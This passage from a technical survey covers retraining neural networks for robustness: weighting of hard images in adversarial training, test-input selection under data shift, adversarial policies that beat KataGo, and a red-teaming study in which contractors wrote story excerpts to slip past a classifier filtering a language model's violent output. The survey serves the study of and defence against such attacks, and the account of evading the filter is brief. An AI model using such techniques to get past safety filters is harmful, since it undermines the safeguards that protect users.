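BCE is cross-entropy with an added term that penalises a high probability for any wrong class. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the output probabilities. The last factor is the hardness weight, where p_y(x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct class for the clean image. If this probability is 0.9, the KL term has a weight of 0.1, and if it is 0.2, the weight is 0.8.

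For hard images, GAIRAT puts more weight on classifying them correctly under attack, whereas MART puts more weight on giving the same output with and without the attack. A network's output can stay the same even when it is wrong, so under MART the network does not have to bend its decision boundary as much around a hard image.

Giving hard inputs more weight shows little sign of an advantage under AutoAttack. Among the published results that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues list, MART has a robust accuracy of 56.29% with additional data. The earlier method with 59.53% used the same data and network design, but gave its penalty for unstable outputs the same weight for every image. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that MART's weights do harm. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the weight in MART's penalty with their own, based on κ, and found little effect.

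### Training on only easy or only hard images

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often falls while accuracy on the training images keeps rising, which is known as robust overfitting. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that hard images cause this.

The journal version (2024) defines the difficulty of an image x by comparing it with an image x̃ drawn at random from the same training set:

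d(x) = P(L̄(x) > L̄(x̃)) + ½ P(L̄(x) = L̄(x̃))

L̄ is the loss on the attacked image, averaged over all rounds of training. An image's difficulty is its rank by L̄, so an image with a higher average loss than 90% of the training set scores about 0.9. The easiest images of a class look much alike, while the hardest vary widely, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. The ranking depends mainly on the images and the attack, and hardly at all on the network design or the length of training.

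Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, either the easiest, the hardest or a random set, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training at 8/255, the random images led to robust overfitting, unlike the easiest ones. Networks trained on the hardest images had robust test accuracy close to chance, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser helped. With ordinary training, networks still learned something useful from the hardest images.

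The hard images were still useful, however. Adding progressively harder images to the easiest 10,000 improved robust accuracy, provided the researchers stopped training before overfitting began. The EasyCore results follow the same pattern.

They also trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and tracked its loss on ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest group. When it later began to fall quickly on the hardest groups, robust error on test images rose. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since other things also change late in training.

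Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had looked at the same late stage of training and drawn the opposite conclusion. They blamed overfitting on the many images that already withstand attack, which reduce the influence of the rest on training. Giving hard images more weight should help if they are right, but hurt if Liu and colleagues are. The results of Hitaj and colleagues favour Liu and colleagues' view, although a 2.8-point deficit on one network is modest evidence.

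### Why hard images might do harm

The theory that Liu and colleagues offer starts with a linear classifier and two classes. Inputs from one class scatter around the point rη and those from the other around −rη, where η is a direction and r sets the distance between the classes. If r is small, the classes overlap and the inputs are hard. The data contain several groups with different values of r, and the classifier trains on just one of them. Its error under attack on a group k is then

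error = Φ(r_k g − ε)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the change. The factor g measures how closely the classifier's learned direction matches the true direction η, and it equals 1 for a perfect match. Liu and colleagues prove that g increases with the value of r in the training group, so training on easier inputs brings the learned direction closer to η.

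If a test group has r_k = 2, and g is 0.9 after training on easy inputs and 0.6 after training on hard ones, the errors without an attack are Φ(1.8) = 3.6% and Φ(1.2) = 11.5%, a difference of 7.9 points. Under an attack with ε = 1, they are Φ(0.8) = 21.2% and Φ(0.2) = 42.1%, a difference of 20.9 points. The same poor direction adds more error under attack because the attack has already removed most of the margin.

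This difference grows with ε as long as both errors are below 50%, which covers most cases of practical interest. Liu and colleagues state that it always grows, but it can't grow forever, because both errors approach 100% when the permitted changes are very large.

A second theorem, for neural networks, gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in the input that caused it. The bound rises with the ambiguity of the training labels, with ε, and with how closely the network fits the attacked training images. Intuitively, if two similar images have different labels, a network can fit both only by changing its output steeply between them. An attacker then needs only a small change to the image to change the predicted label.

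The researchers checked this by estimating the constant for their networks trained at 8/255. The estimates were about 145,000 after training on the easiest images, 936,000 after training on random ones and 5.7 million after training on the hardest. This order matches the prediction, but the estimates are upper limits on the constant and the theorem gives a lower limit, so they don't test the theorem directly.

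Both results assume that training continues until the model fits its data closely. That may be why stopping early let the networks benefit from harder images.

### Giving hard images less weight

If fitting hard images causes the damage, reducing their weight should help. Liu and colleagues tested this by weighting each image in proportion to the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack. An image with a probability of 0.8 counts eight times as much as one with 0.1. This weighting is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT's.

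They added these weights to a fast form of adversarial training, which stores the change found for each image and starts from it in the next round. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15% with the weights and 44.48% without them.

They had more success changing the labels. They mixed the true label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1, with a running average of the network's own outputs under attack. This makes the target for a hard image easier to reach. Robust accuracy rose to 51.17%, about the same as the strongest competing fast method, which needed more than four times as much computation.

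Liu and colleagues took the comparison figures from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning the methods, so some of the difference may come from other details of training. The 1.67-point gain from weights alone is small enough for those details to matter. However, it was measured with AutoAttack, which is much less likely than PGD alone to overestimate robustness.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary retraining. They took an adversarially trained network and continued training it on additional images. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack started at 52.01%. Training with equal weights raised it to 54.11% after one round and 55.49% after five. Training with less weight on hard images and a penalty for unstable outputs raised it to 54.69% after one round and 56.99% after five.

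The additional images therefore added 3.5 points, and the special treatment added another 1.5. Because the experiment combined two changes, we don't know how much the weights contributed. Extra data would probably help an engineer more than any scheme for weighting it.

### Keeping the hardest half of each batch

Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result for hard inputs in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*. They had already presented the paper at EUSIPCO 2022, a signal-processing conference, so the two versions count as one experiment.

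Their method runs PGD on a small batch of clean images and combines the clean and altered versions into one larger batch. It computes the loss for every image in this batch, keeps the half with the highest loss, and updates the network's weights using only those. It selects again for each batch, so an image left out in one round can return in the next.

Mendonça and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It beat a random choice of clean and altered images in both clean and robust accuracy, more clearly in clean accuracy. They measured robust accuracy using PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255, the same attack that produced the training images, because it needs less computation than AutoAttack. GAIRAT also showed clear, repeatable gains under PGD, so the method must be tested against a stronger attack before this result can count as evidence of robustness.

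The comparison with random selection also fails to control for the mix of clean and altered images. Early in training, the highest-loss half contained mostly altered images, but after a few rounds the share of clean images grew until they were the majority. Training more on clean images usually raises clean accuracy, whichever images are chosen. A better baseline would choose images at random but match the method's mix of clean and altered images in every round.

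The method also saves very little computation. Training for 200 rounds took 19,771 seconds with half of each batch and 20,200 seconds with all of it, a saving of about 2%. A small saving is expected, because the method must attack every image before it can rank them. Twenty steps of PGD require 20 forward and 20 backward passes for each clean image. Computing the losses takes two more forward passes, one for each version of the image, and a full update takes two more backward passes. Skipping half of the update saves one of these 44 passes, or 2.3%.

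A variant in which the share of images kept changes from round to round took 15,261 seconds when stopped after 150 rounds. Stopping any of these methods three quarters of the way through would save about as much time.

### Work from 2025

More recent work also tries to limit the harm from hard images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that constraining how a network learns from hard examples lets it use them without the negative effect. Liu and colleagues again recommended giving hard images less emphasis when they presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. EasyCore goes furthest by removing them.

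The evidence now leans against giving hard images more weight, at least when the extra weight pushes the network to classify them correctly under attack. There is weaker evidence on how much it helps to give them less weight. A direct test would train the same network with higher, equal and lower weights for hard images, keep the data and the amount of training fixed, and run AutoAttack on all three versions. It should remove mislabelled images first, since they could make lower weights look better than they are.

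## Retraining after the data have shifted

A network usually makes many more mistakes on data unlike its training data, so there is much more for retraining to correct. But most selection rules rely on the network's outputs, which are less reliable after a shift. One large comparison found that random selection was most often the best method when nearly all of the new data had shifted. In another comparison, the rule that found the most mistakes produced the smallest improvement after retraining.

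### Varying how much of the pool has shifted

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*, mixed unshifted and shifted inputs in 11 proportions, from 0% to 100% shifted. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, IMDb and Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts sorted by topic, with two networks for each. To make shifted images, they rotated, sheared, moved or rescaled ordinary ones, changed their brightness or contrast, or attacked them with FGSM or PGD. Before retraining, the networks averaged 88.80% accuracy when no inputs were shifted and 34.89% when all were.

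The researchers compared random selection with DeepGini, entropy, MCP, DSA and cross entropy-based sampling (CES), which builds a set that resembles the whole pool. They labelled between 1% and 10% of each pool, retrained the network for five or ten more rounds, and tested it on other inputs with the same mix. They retrained 71,280 networks in total.

They first compared retraining on the selected inputs alone with adding them to the original training set. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 10% of the pool labelled. The new test has the same mix of inputs as the pool, and the original test contains only unshifted inputs.

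| Share of pool shifted | New test, selected inputs alone | New test, original data added | Original test, selected inputs alone | Original test, original data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +29.68 | +25.89 | −27.40 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +7.86 | +10.94 | −8.07 | +0.36 |
| 0% | −0.80 | +0.64 | −0.80 | +0.73 |

When the whole pool had shifted, leaving out the original data gained 3.8 points on the new test but lost 27 on the original one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original data, and did so in the rest of their experiments. Leaving it out might still be reasonable if the network will never be used under the old conditions again, for example because a company has replaced all its cameras.

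When the original data were kept in the image experiments, a 10% budget added 1,000 images to 40,000 or 50,000 old ones, so the new images made up about 2% of the total.

### When random selection comes first

For the image datasets, Hu and colleagues counted how often each rule gave the highest accuracy on the new test. Each row below covers 192 comparisons, from three datasets, two networks, eight kinds of shift and four budgets.

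| Share of pool shifted | Random selection | CES | DeepGini, entropy and MCP together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 47 | 34 |
| 90% | 86 | 38 | 41 |
| 80% | 75 | 43 | 45 |
| 70% | 64 | 37 | 71 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 108 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 168 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that random selection beats the other rules once at least 70% of the pool has shifted. At 70%, no single rule came first more often than random selection, but DeepGini, entropy and MCP did when counted together. These three rules all favour uncertain inputs, so they partly split the first places between them. A threshold of 80% is safer.

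Random selection's advantage also depends on the dataset. With fully shifted pools, it came first in 39 of 64 comparisons on MNIST and 35 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it came first in only 16, barely ahead of CES with 15 and DeepGini with 14. These counts don't measure how large the differences in accuracy were.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the original network has already learned about the pool. If most of the pool resembles the original training data, the network's predictions tend to be uncertain on the few shifted inputs, so selecting by uncertainty picks out what it has not yet learned. If nearly all the inputs are new, a representative sample is more useful for retraining than the most uncertain inputs.

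They also found that uncertainty rules selected too many inputs from some classes. They measured this imbalance by the variance in the number of selected inputs per class. For 100 inputs in three classes, a split of 30, 30 and 40 has a variance of about 22, and a split of 90, 5 and 5 has a variance of about 1,606. With fully shifted pools, the average variance was 479 for entropy, 430 for DeepGini and 189 for random selection. However, they found no clear evidence that balancing the classes by itself improves retraining.

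### DAT: uncertain familiar inputs and random unfamiliar ones

Based on these results, Hu and colleagues designed distribution-aware test selection (DAT), which treats the two kinds of input differently:

1. Train a detector, a separate network that scores how unlike the original training data an input is.
2. Use the detector to divide the pool into familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
3. Give at most a share δ of the labels to familiar inputs, choosing those with the highest DeepGini scores.
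4. For the remaining labels, draw a random set of unfamiliar inputs 1,000 times and keep the set whose predicted classes best match those of the test set.

When DAT was added to the comparison, it came first in 66 of 192 cases with fully shifted pools, and random selection came first in 51. With 80% of the pool shifted, DAT came first in 86 cases and random selection in 28.

Most of DAT's success seems to come from the random draw in step 4. The researchers set δ to 0.01 on MNIST, so with 1,000 labels DeepGini chose at most ten of the images. When they removed the detector and used step 4 for the whole selection, the average number of first places across all 11 proportions fell only from 61 to 49. DAT is largely random selection with a correction for chance imbalances, as is DRE, which Guo and colleagues built for adversarial training.

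The tests of DAT also relied on information that an engineer may not have. Hu and colleagues trained the image detectors on the same eight kinds of alteration that appeared in the pool, but an engineer seldom knows in advance how the data will change. They also chose the values of δ by experiment, apparently using the same comparisons they used to evaluate DAT. Step 4 uses the test inputs without their labels, although an engineer could match the pool instead.

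The results on natural shifts are therefore more informative. One dataset, iWildCam, contains animal photographs taken by automatic cameras, and the shift comes from using different cameras. DAT's average accuracy gain was 1.61 points larger than that of random selection and 8.60 points larger than DeepGini's, so random selection beat DeepGini by about 7 points. DeepGini did well with a network trained on all 129,809 original photographs, but it did much worse than random selection with networks trained on only 1,000 or 2,000, evidently because the outputs of an inaccurate network are a poor basis for choosing what to label.

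On Newsgroups, DAT scored 4.75 points higher than random selection and 11.12 points higher than DeepGini. The shifted posts came from ten topics that were missing from the original training data, so the networks had to learn new classes, which is a more drastic change than a new camera. On IMDb, where the shifted data added product reviews to film reviews, DAT scored 1.07 points higher than random selection and 0.55 points higher than DeepGini. The paper's largest reported improvement, about 30 points, is DAT's lead over CES on Newsgroups.

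### Fifteen rules in thirty settings

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GAIRAT, presented a broader comparison at FSE, a software-engineering conference. They tested 15 rules, including random selection and DAT, on 13 networks and four kinds of data:

- handwritten digits from MNIST;
- film reviews from IMDb;
- Android packages from AndroZoo, which the network sorts into malware and harmless software;
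- road images from Udacity, from which the network predicts a steering angle.

Thirteen of the 30 settings used the original test data. In the other 17, half of the inputs had shifted because of corruption, attack, the passage of time, or a change in their source or in how common each class was. The labelling budgets were 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, chosen from pools of 5,614 to 25,000.

Zhang and colleagues define the retraining gain as

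gain = acc(M′, X without S) − acc(M, X without S)

Here M is the original network, M′ is the retrained one, and X without S is the test set with the selected inputs removed. Leaving out S prevents inputs used for retraining from inflating the measured accuracy. For steering angles, "accuracy" means 1 minus the root-mean-square error, so a gain in those settings means a lower error rather than more correct answers.

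The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, over all four budgets and all the settings in which each rule could run.

| Selection rule | Settings | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 30 | 4.46 |
| PACE | 30 | 4.44 |
| Neuron coverage | 30 | 4.39 |
| KMNC | 30 | 4.29 |
| GD | 30 | 4.18 |
| Random selection | 30 | 4.04 |
| DAT | 22 | 4.01 |
| Entropy | 22 | 3.69 |
| DeepGini | 22 | 3.59 |
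| STD | 30 | 3.24 |
| MCP | 22 | 2.85 |
| DSA | 22 | −0.28 |

PACE groups similar inputs and takes representatives from each group. KMNC is the finer version of neuron coverage. GD and STD use features from another trained network to look for a varied set of inputs. Three other rules, designed for estimating a network's accuracy, averaged between 1.46 and 3.50.

These averages are not all comparable, because five of the rules need class probabilities and can't run on the eight steering settings. In the 22 classification settings, KMNC had the highest average gain, at 4.37 points, followed by GD at 4.31 and random selection at roughly 4.2. DAT and MCP, the two rules designed only for retraining, both averaged less than random selection. This is a useful second test of DAT, although the papers have one author in common.

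LSA and PACE each beat random selection by an average of 0.4 points over 30 settings, but that lead comes from a single steering setting, Udacity-Adv, in which half of the images are adversarial. PACE gained 40.66 points there, LSA 39.49 and random selection roughly 24. That lead of about 16 points adds 0.5 to the average, so without Udacity-Adv, random selection would be level with both rules or slightly ahead.

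MCP's low average is harder to reconcile with a 2022 study by Hu and colleagues, in which MCP came first more often than any other rule when half of the pool had shifted. The label budgets may explain part of the difference. MCP has 90 possible groups for ten-class data, so a budget of 50 to 200 labels gives each group about two at most, whereas Hu and colleagues had up to 1,000 labels for their image datasets.

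### Finding mistakes and improving the network

Ma and colleagues expected the most uncertain inputs both to reveal mistakes and to improve the network when it trains on them. Later work treats these as separate aims. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, by Hu et al., separates methods for finding faults from methods for choosing retraining data. The results of Zhang and colleagues show how much the two aims can differ.

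The table covers the 22 classification settings. A selected set contained 125 inputs on average.

| Selection rule | Mistakes found per selected set | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | −0.28 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 3.59 |
| Entropy | 59 | 3.69 |
| Random selection | about 16 | about 4.2 |
| GD | about 16 | 4.31 |
| KMNC | about 14 | 4.37 |

DSA compares an input's distance from training examples of its predicted class with its distance from other classes. The networks misclassified more than four fifths of the inputs DSA selected, yet on average they became slightly less accurate after training on those inputs. The rules with the largest gains selected no more misclassified inputs than random selection did.

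Much of DSA's poor average comes from Android packages. Retraining on the packages it selected lowered accuracy by 23.26 points for packages from 2018 and by 27.90 points for those from 2019. Zhang and colleagues retrained these networks on the selected packages alone, and the networks had misclassified nearly every package DSA selected. A network retrained only on inputs it misclassified sees no examples of what it already classifies correctly, so it may start to reverse its correct predictions too.

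Mistakes can't be the whole explanation. On the same packages, STD's sets contained only about four mistakes each, but retraining on them still lowered accuracy by about 14 points in both years. The sets were varied but apparently too unusual to serve as the only training data. Without the seven Android settings, DSA's average gain is about 3.6 points, more than MCP's but less than random selection's gain of roughly 5.

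The way gain is measured also puts selection rules that find many mistakes at a disadvantage. The selected inputs are removed from the test set along with any mistakes among them, so the retrained network has fewer left to correct. LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, misclassified 514 of 10,000 images. DeepGini's selection included about 69 of these mistakes, leaving 445, while random selection included about 7, leaving 507. The gain was 3.41 points with DeepGini and 3.94 with random selection, but in both cases retraining removed about 76% of the remaining mistakes.

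In that setting, the advantage of random selection comes almost entirely from the way results are measured. The same effect probably explains part of DeepGini's overall deficit of 0.6 points. It can't explain DSA's result, because removing 105 mistakes from a pool of 10,000 or more lowers a rule's result by at most about one point. A separate test set, like the one Hu and colleagues used, avoids the problem.

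### Adversarial inputs made in advance

The largest gains came when half of the test set was adversarial. For images and Android packages, Zhang and colleagues made equal numbers of adversarial inputs with FGSM, BIM and PGD. For film reviews, they replaced words with synonyms or swapped words. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with two of the MNIST figures rounded.

| Selection rule | MNIST-Adv | IMDb-Adv | AndroZoo-Adv |
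|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 38.34 | 7.49 | 5.45 |
| DeepGini | 33 | 8.23 | 5.81 |
| Entropy | 35.99 | 8.30 | 5.80 |
| KMNC | 37.42 | 8.72 | 6.51 |
| DAT | 34.48 | 9.07 | 6.21 |
| MCP | 25 | 2.89 | 6.11 |
| DSA | 37.01 | 5.98 | −9.21 |

Random selection did better than the other six rules on MNIST-Adv, but DeepGini, entropy, KMNC and DAT all beat it on IMDb-Adv and AndroZoo-Adv. STD had the largest gain on IMDb-Adv, at 10.41 points, but lost 0.72 points on AndroZoo-Adv. Non-random selection can therefore help when part of the pool is adversarial, but no rule beat random selection on all three datasets.

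On MNIST-Adv, the model misclassified every image DSA selected and about half of those selected at random. Retraining on DSA's selection still produced a slightly smaller gain than retraining on the random one. Once a labelled set contained a few dozen adversarial images, adding more of them evidently brought little benefit.

These gains do not measure robust accuracy, because half of each test set is not adversarial and the researchers made the other half before retraining. As with the other stored test sets, those adversarial inputs were not made to attack the retrained model.

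The size of the gain on MNIST-Adv is a reason for doubt. The original network, a LeNet-5, classified 98.68% of ordinary digits correctly but only 50.06% of the mixed set, so it got about 1% of the altered digits right. Random selection raised accuracy on the mixed set to 88.4%. If accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same, the retrained network classified about 78% of the altered ones correctly.

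It did so after training on an average of about 62 altered images. Guo and colleagues used adversarial training on 5,000 images to bring a LeNet-5 to 63.85% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two experiments may differ in how much they allowed each image to be altered, but 62 stored examples are unlikely to have produced a more robust network. More likely, the network learned to ignore the pattern these attacks leave.

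### Small budgets and the choice of training data

The number of labels hardly affected how the rules ranked at finding mistakes, but it greatly affected how they ranked for retraining. STD's average gain rose from 0.89 points with 50 labels to 4.76 with 200, which moved it from last place to first. GD also moved up, while DeepGini, entropy and both coverage rules moved down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a diversity rule needs enough labels to cover the different kinds of input. With only 50, it may choose mostly unusual cases.

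One IMDb network was also retrained with budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels, using unshifted reviews. GD raised accuracy by 4.90 points, random selection by 4.50, DAT by 3.90 and DeepGini by 3.42. STD raised it by only 1.43, so its improvement with larger budgets doesn't hold everywhere. With 50 to 200 labels, random selection had lowered this network's accuracy by 0.95 points. When a network already handles its data well, retraining on a small selection can do more harm than good, and it may be better to wait for more labels.

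Like Hu and colleagues, they compared the two ways of retraining. On steering data, adding the selected images to the original training set gave an average gain of 3.72 points, about two points more than using the selected images alone. Nearly all of this difference comes from Udacity-Adv, where the gain was 27.9 points with the original training set included and 7.9 without it. In the other seven steering settings, using the selected images alone gave a slightly larger average gain, 0.8 points compared with 0.3.

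For Android packages, retraining on the selected inputs alone was better in 25 of 28 cases, by an average of 0.95 points. Each package is represented by 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them "no". Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to this form of data, because a small change in the features can change the correct answer, and training on the new packages alone helps the network learn such changes.

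The advice to keep the original data therefore applies less generally than the 2022 results suggest, although those experiments measured the loss on old data more directly. Both ways of retraining use the same labels, so an engineer can try both and compare them on held-out inputs from the old and new conditions.

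## Retraining against an opponent that adapts

Researchers have to attack a retrained network again to learn whether retraining protects against new failures as well as known ones. In the board game Go, retraining stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers soon beat the retrained network. For text classifiers, retraining doubled the time people needed to find a failure and protected against some new attacks but not others. None of these experiments compared a selection rule with random selection.

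### A weakness in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

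KataGo learned by playing against itself. Self-play resembles adversarial training because the opponent always tries to win, so one might expect it to leave few weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training another program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could make only legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply.

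Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. However, the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot despite giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone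 head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A rule that selects uncertain inputs would therefore have missed most of these positions, as it would miss the confident errors that Goodfellow and colleagues found in digit classification.

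### Training on hand-picked positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits and 5.8% of 2,050 games at a single visit.

Wang and colleagues then trained the old attacker further against the newer networks, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against two later versions of KataGo. The table gives the attacker's win rate.

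| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Trained further | 4,096 | 75% |
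| May 2024 | Trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

The rise from 47% to 75% means that another year of the same defence failed to remove the weakness, even though in February 2024 the developers had added positions from the attackers that beat the December network. It doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the two figures come from different attackers.

Updating the attack also took little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 GPU-days of training beyond the previous year's attacker. KataGo received about 15,600 GPU-days of training between those two versions. Most of that was ordinary self-play, so the comparison is a poor measure of the compute needed for defence, but an attacker who already has a working strategy can evidently adapt it with little further training.

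Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack on the December 2023 network. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the old attacker that had not yet learned the ring strategy. The new attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Extra search helped KataGo more against this attack than against the ring attack.

Training on the hand-picked positions did stop the original attack, which years of self-play had not done. No control network received equal training without these positions, but the attacker's win rate fell steadily after the developers introduced them. The developers also kept the amount of this training small to preserve the network's strength in ordinary games. More of it, with more varied attacks, might have worked better.

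### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the 2022 KataGo network and training its attacker. The network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze the network and trained the attacker further against it. They repeated this for nine rounds.

At 256 visits, each retrained network soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. The researchers then tested the last network against three attackers it had not trained against. The compute used to train each attacker is given as a percentage of the compute used to train the defended network.

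| New attacker | Training cost | Visits per move | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next attacker in the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Next attacker in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Trained separately from an early version | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Trained separately from an early version | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Trained separately from the original attacker | 9% | 512 | 91% |

The defence did help when KataGo searched enough. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended network, while the attacker that started from an early version won only 4% against the defended one. That attacker is closer to a real outsider than the next attacker in the series, which had trained against every earlier version of the network, as an outsider couldn't.

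But a poor result for one attacker is weak evidence of robustness. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 also did badly against their opponents, yet the last attacker in the series beat all of those opponents, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers' training had got stuck. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a related problem with other agents trained by reinforcement learning. It tested six defences against 432 attackers with different training settings, and the settings that worked best against one defence were seldom the best against another.

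All the attackers in the series captured a ring-shaped group. They varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, but these changes matter little to a human defender. The network apparently learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general rule.

New attackers generally beat the older networks too, so retraining in Go seems to have removed only part of a weakness, and the next attacker then found the rest. This differs from the earlier example of a network with two weights, where retraining replaced one weakness with another.

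Retraining also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of its games against the last retrained one when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength and robustness in Go, so the decline may come from playing nearly a fifth of the training games against a weak and peculiar opponent.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds. An attack on an image takes only a few steps, but an attacker that has to learn a whole strategy needs far more computation. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that simple retraining defended other game-playing agents poorly, and that their robustness collapsed when the attackers were retrained and their number changed.

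### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it plays as well as top human players at 32,768 visits.

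The original attacker had never played the transformer but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution alone can't explain the weakness. But the transformer had received less than 3% as much training as the 2022 KataGo network, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

They suspect self-play instead, since a program that meets only copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that both sides misjudge. But self-play may not be the whole cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on a million human games, without self-play, and tested them on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The attack had a 70.44% chance of success against the convolutional network and 23.91% against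 a network that alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. Human games probably contain few large rings as well, so a lack of examples could explain the weakness under both kinds of training.

The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go, winning 60.9% of games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. But the 24 recorded games, like the stored images, don't test the network against an attacker that adapts to it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the old attacker before losing to a retrained one.

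### People looking for failures in a text classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired people to find a network's failures. They trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output by rejecting any sentence in which a character gets hurt. The classifier fails when it accepts a sentence that describes an injury.

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The researchers then added new excerpts in three rounds:

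- 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand to get past the classifier;
- 12,514 paraphrases of these, generated by the language model GPT-3;
- 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time, so every classifier had the same amount of training data. Most of the image experiments described earlier lacked this control.

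| Measure | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining about doubled the time it took to find failures, with no visible loss of ordinary performance. The test of ordinary performance could have missed a small change, because it was based on only two errors. The increase in search time is more certain. The 95% confidence interval for search time without the tool was 16 to 24 minutes before retraining and 31 to 67 minutes after.

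Contractors who could find 100 failures in a given time before retraining would find about 50 after it. This is an improvement, but it offers little security in the situation that concerned Ziegler and colleagues, where a single failure could be catastrophic. The contractors also used the same methods as in training, so the test doesn't measure protection against unfamiliar methods. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

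Excerpts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so retraining had left old weaknesses in place instead of creating new ones, much as in Go.

Random selection would have found almost none of these failures. At the strict setting used for the ordinary test, the baseline classifier missed two injuries among 100,033 excerpts, so people would have to label about 50,000 random excerpts to find one miss. Replacing 18,910 ordinary excerpts with deliberately collected ones doubled the time needed to find a failure, which is good evidence for searching for failures deliberately. This result doesn't support any selection rule, because the contractors wrote new text instead of choosing from an existing pool.

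### Protection against attacks not used in training

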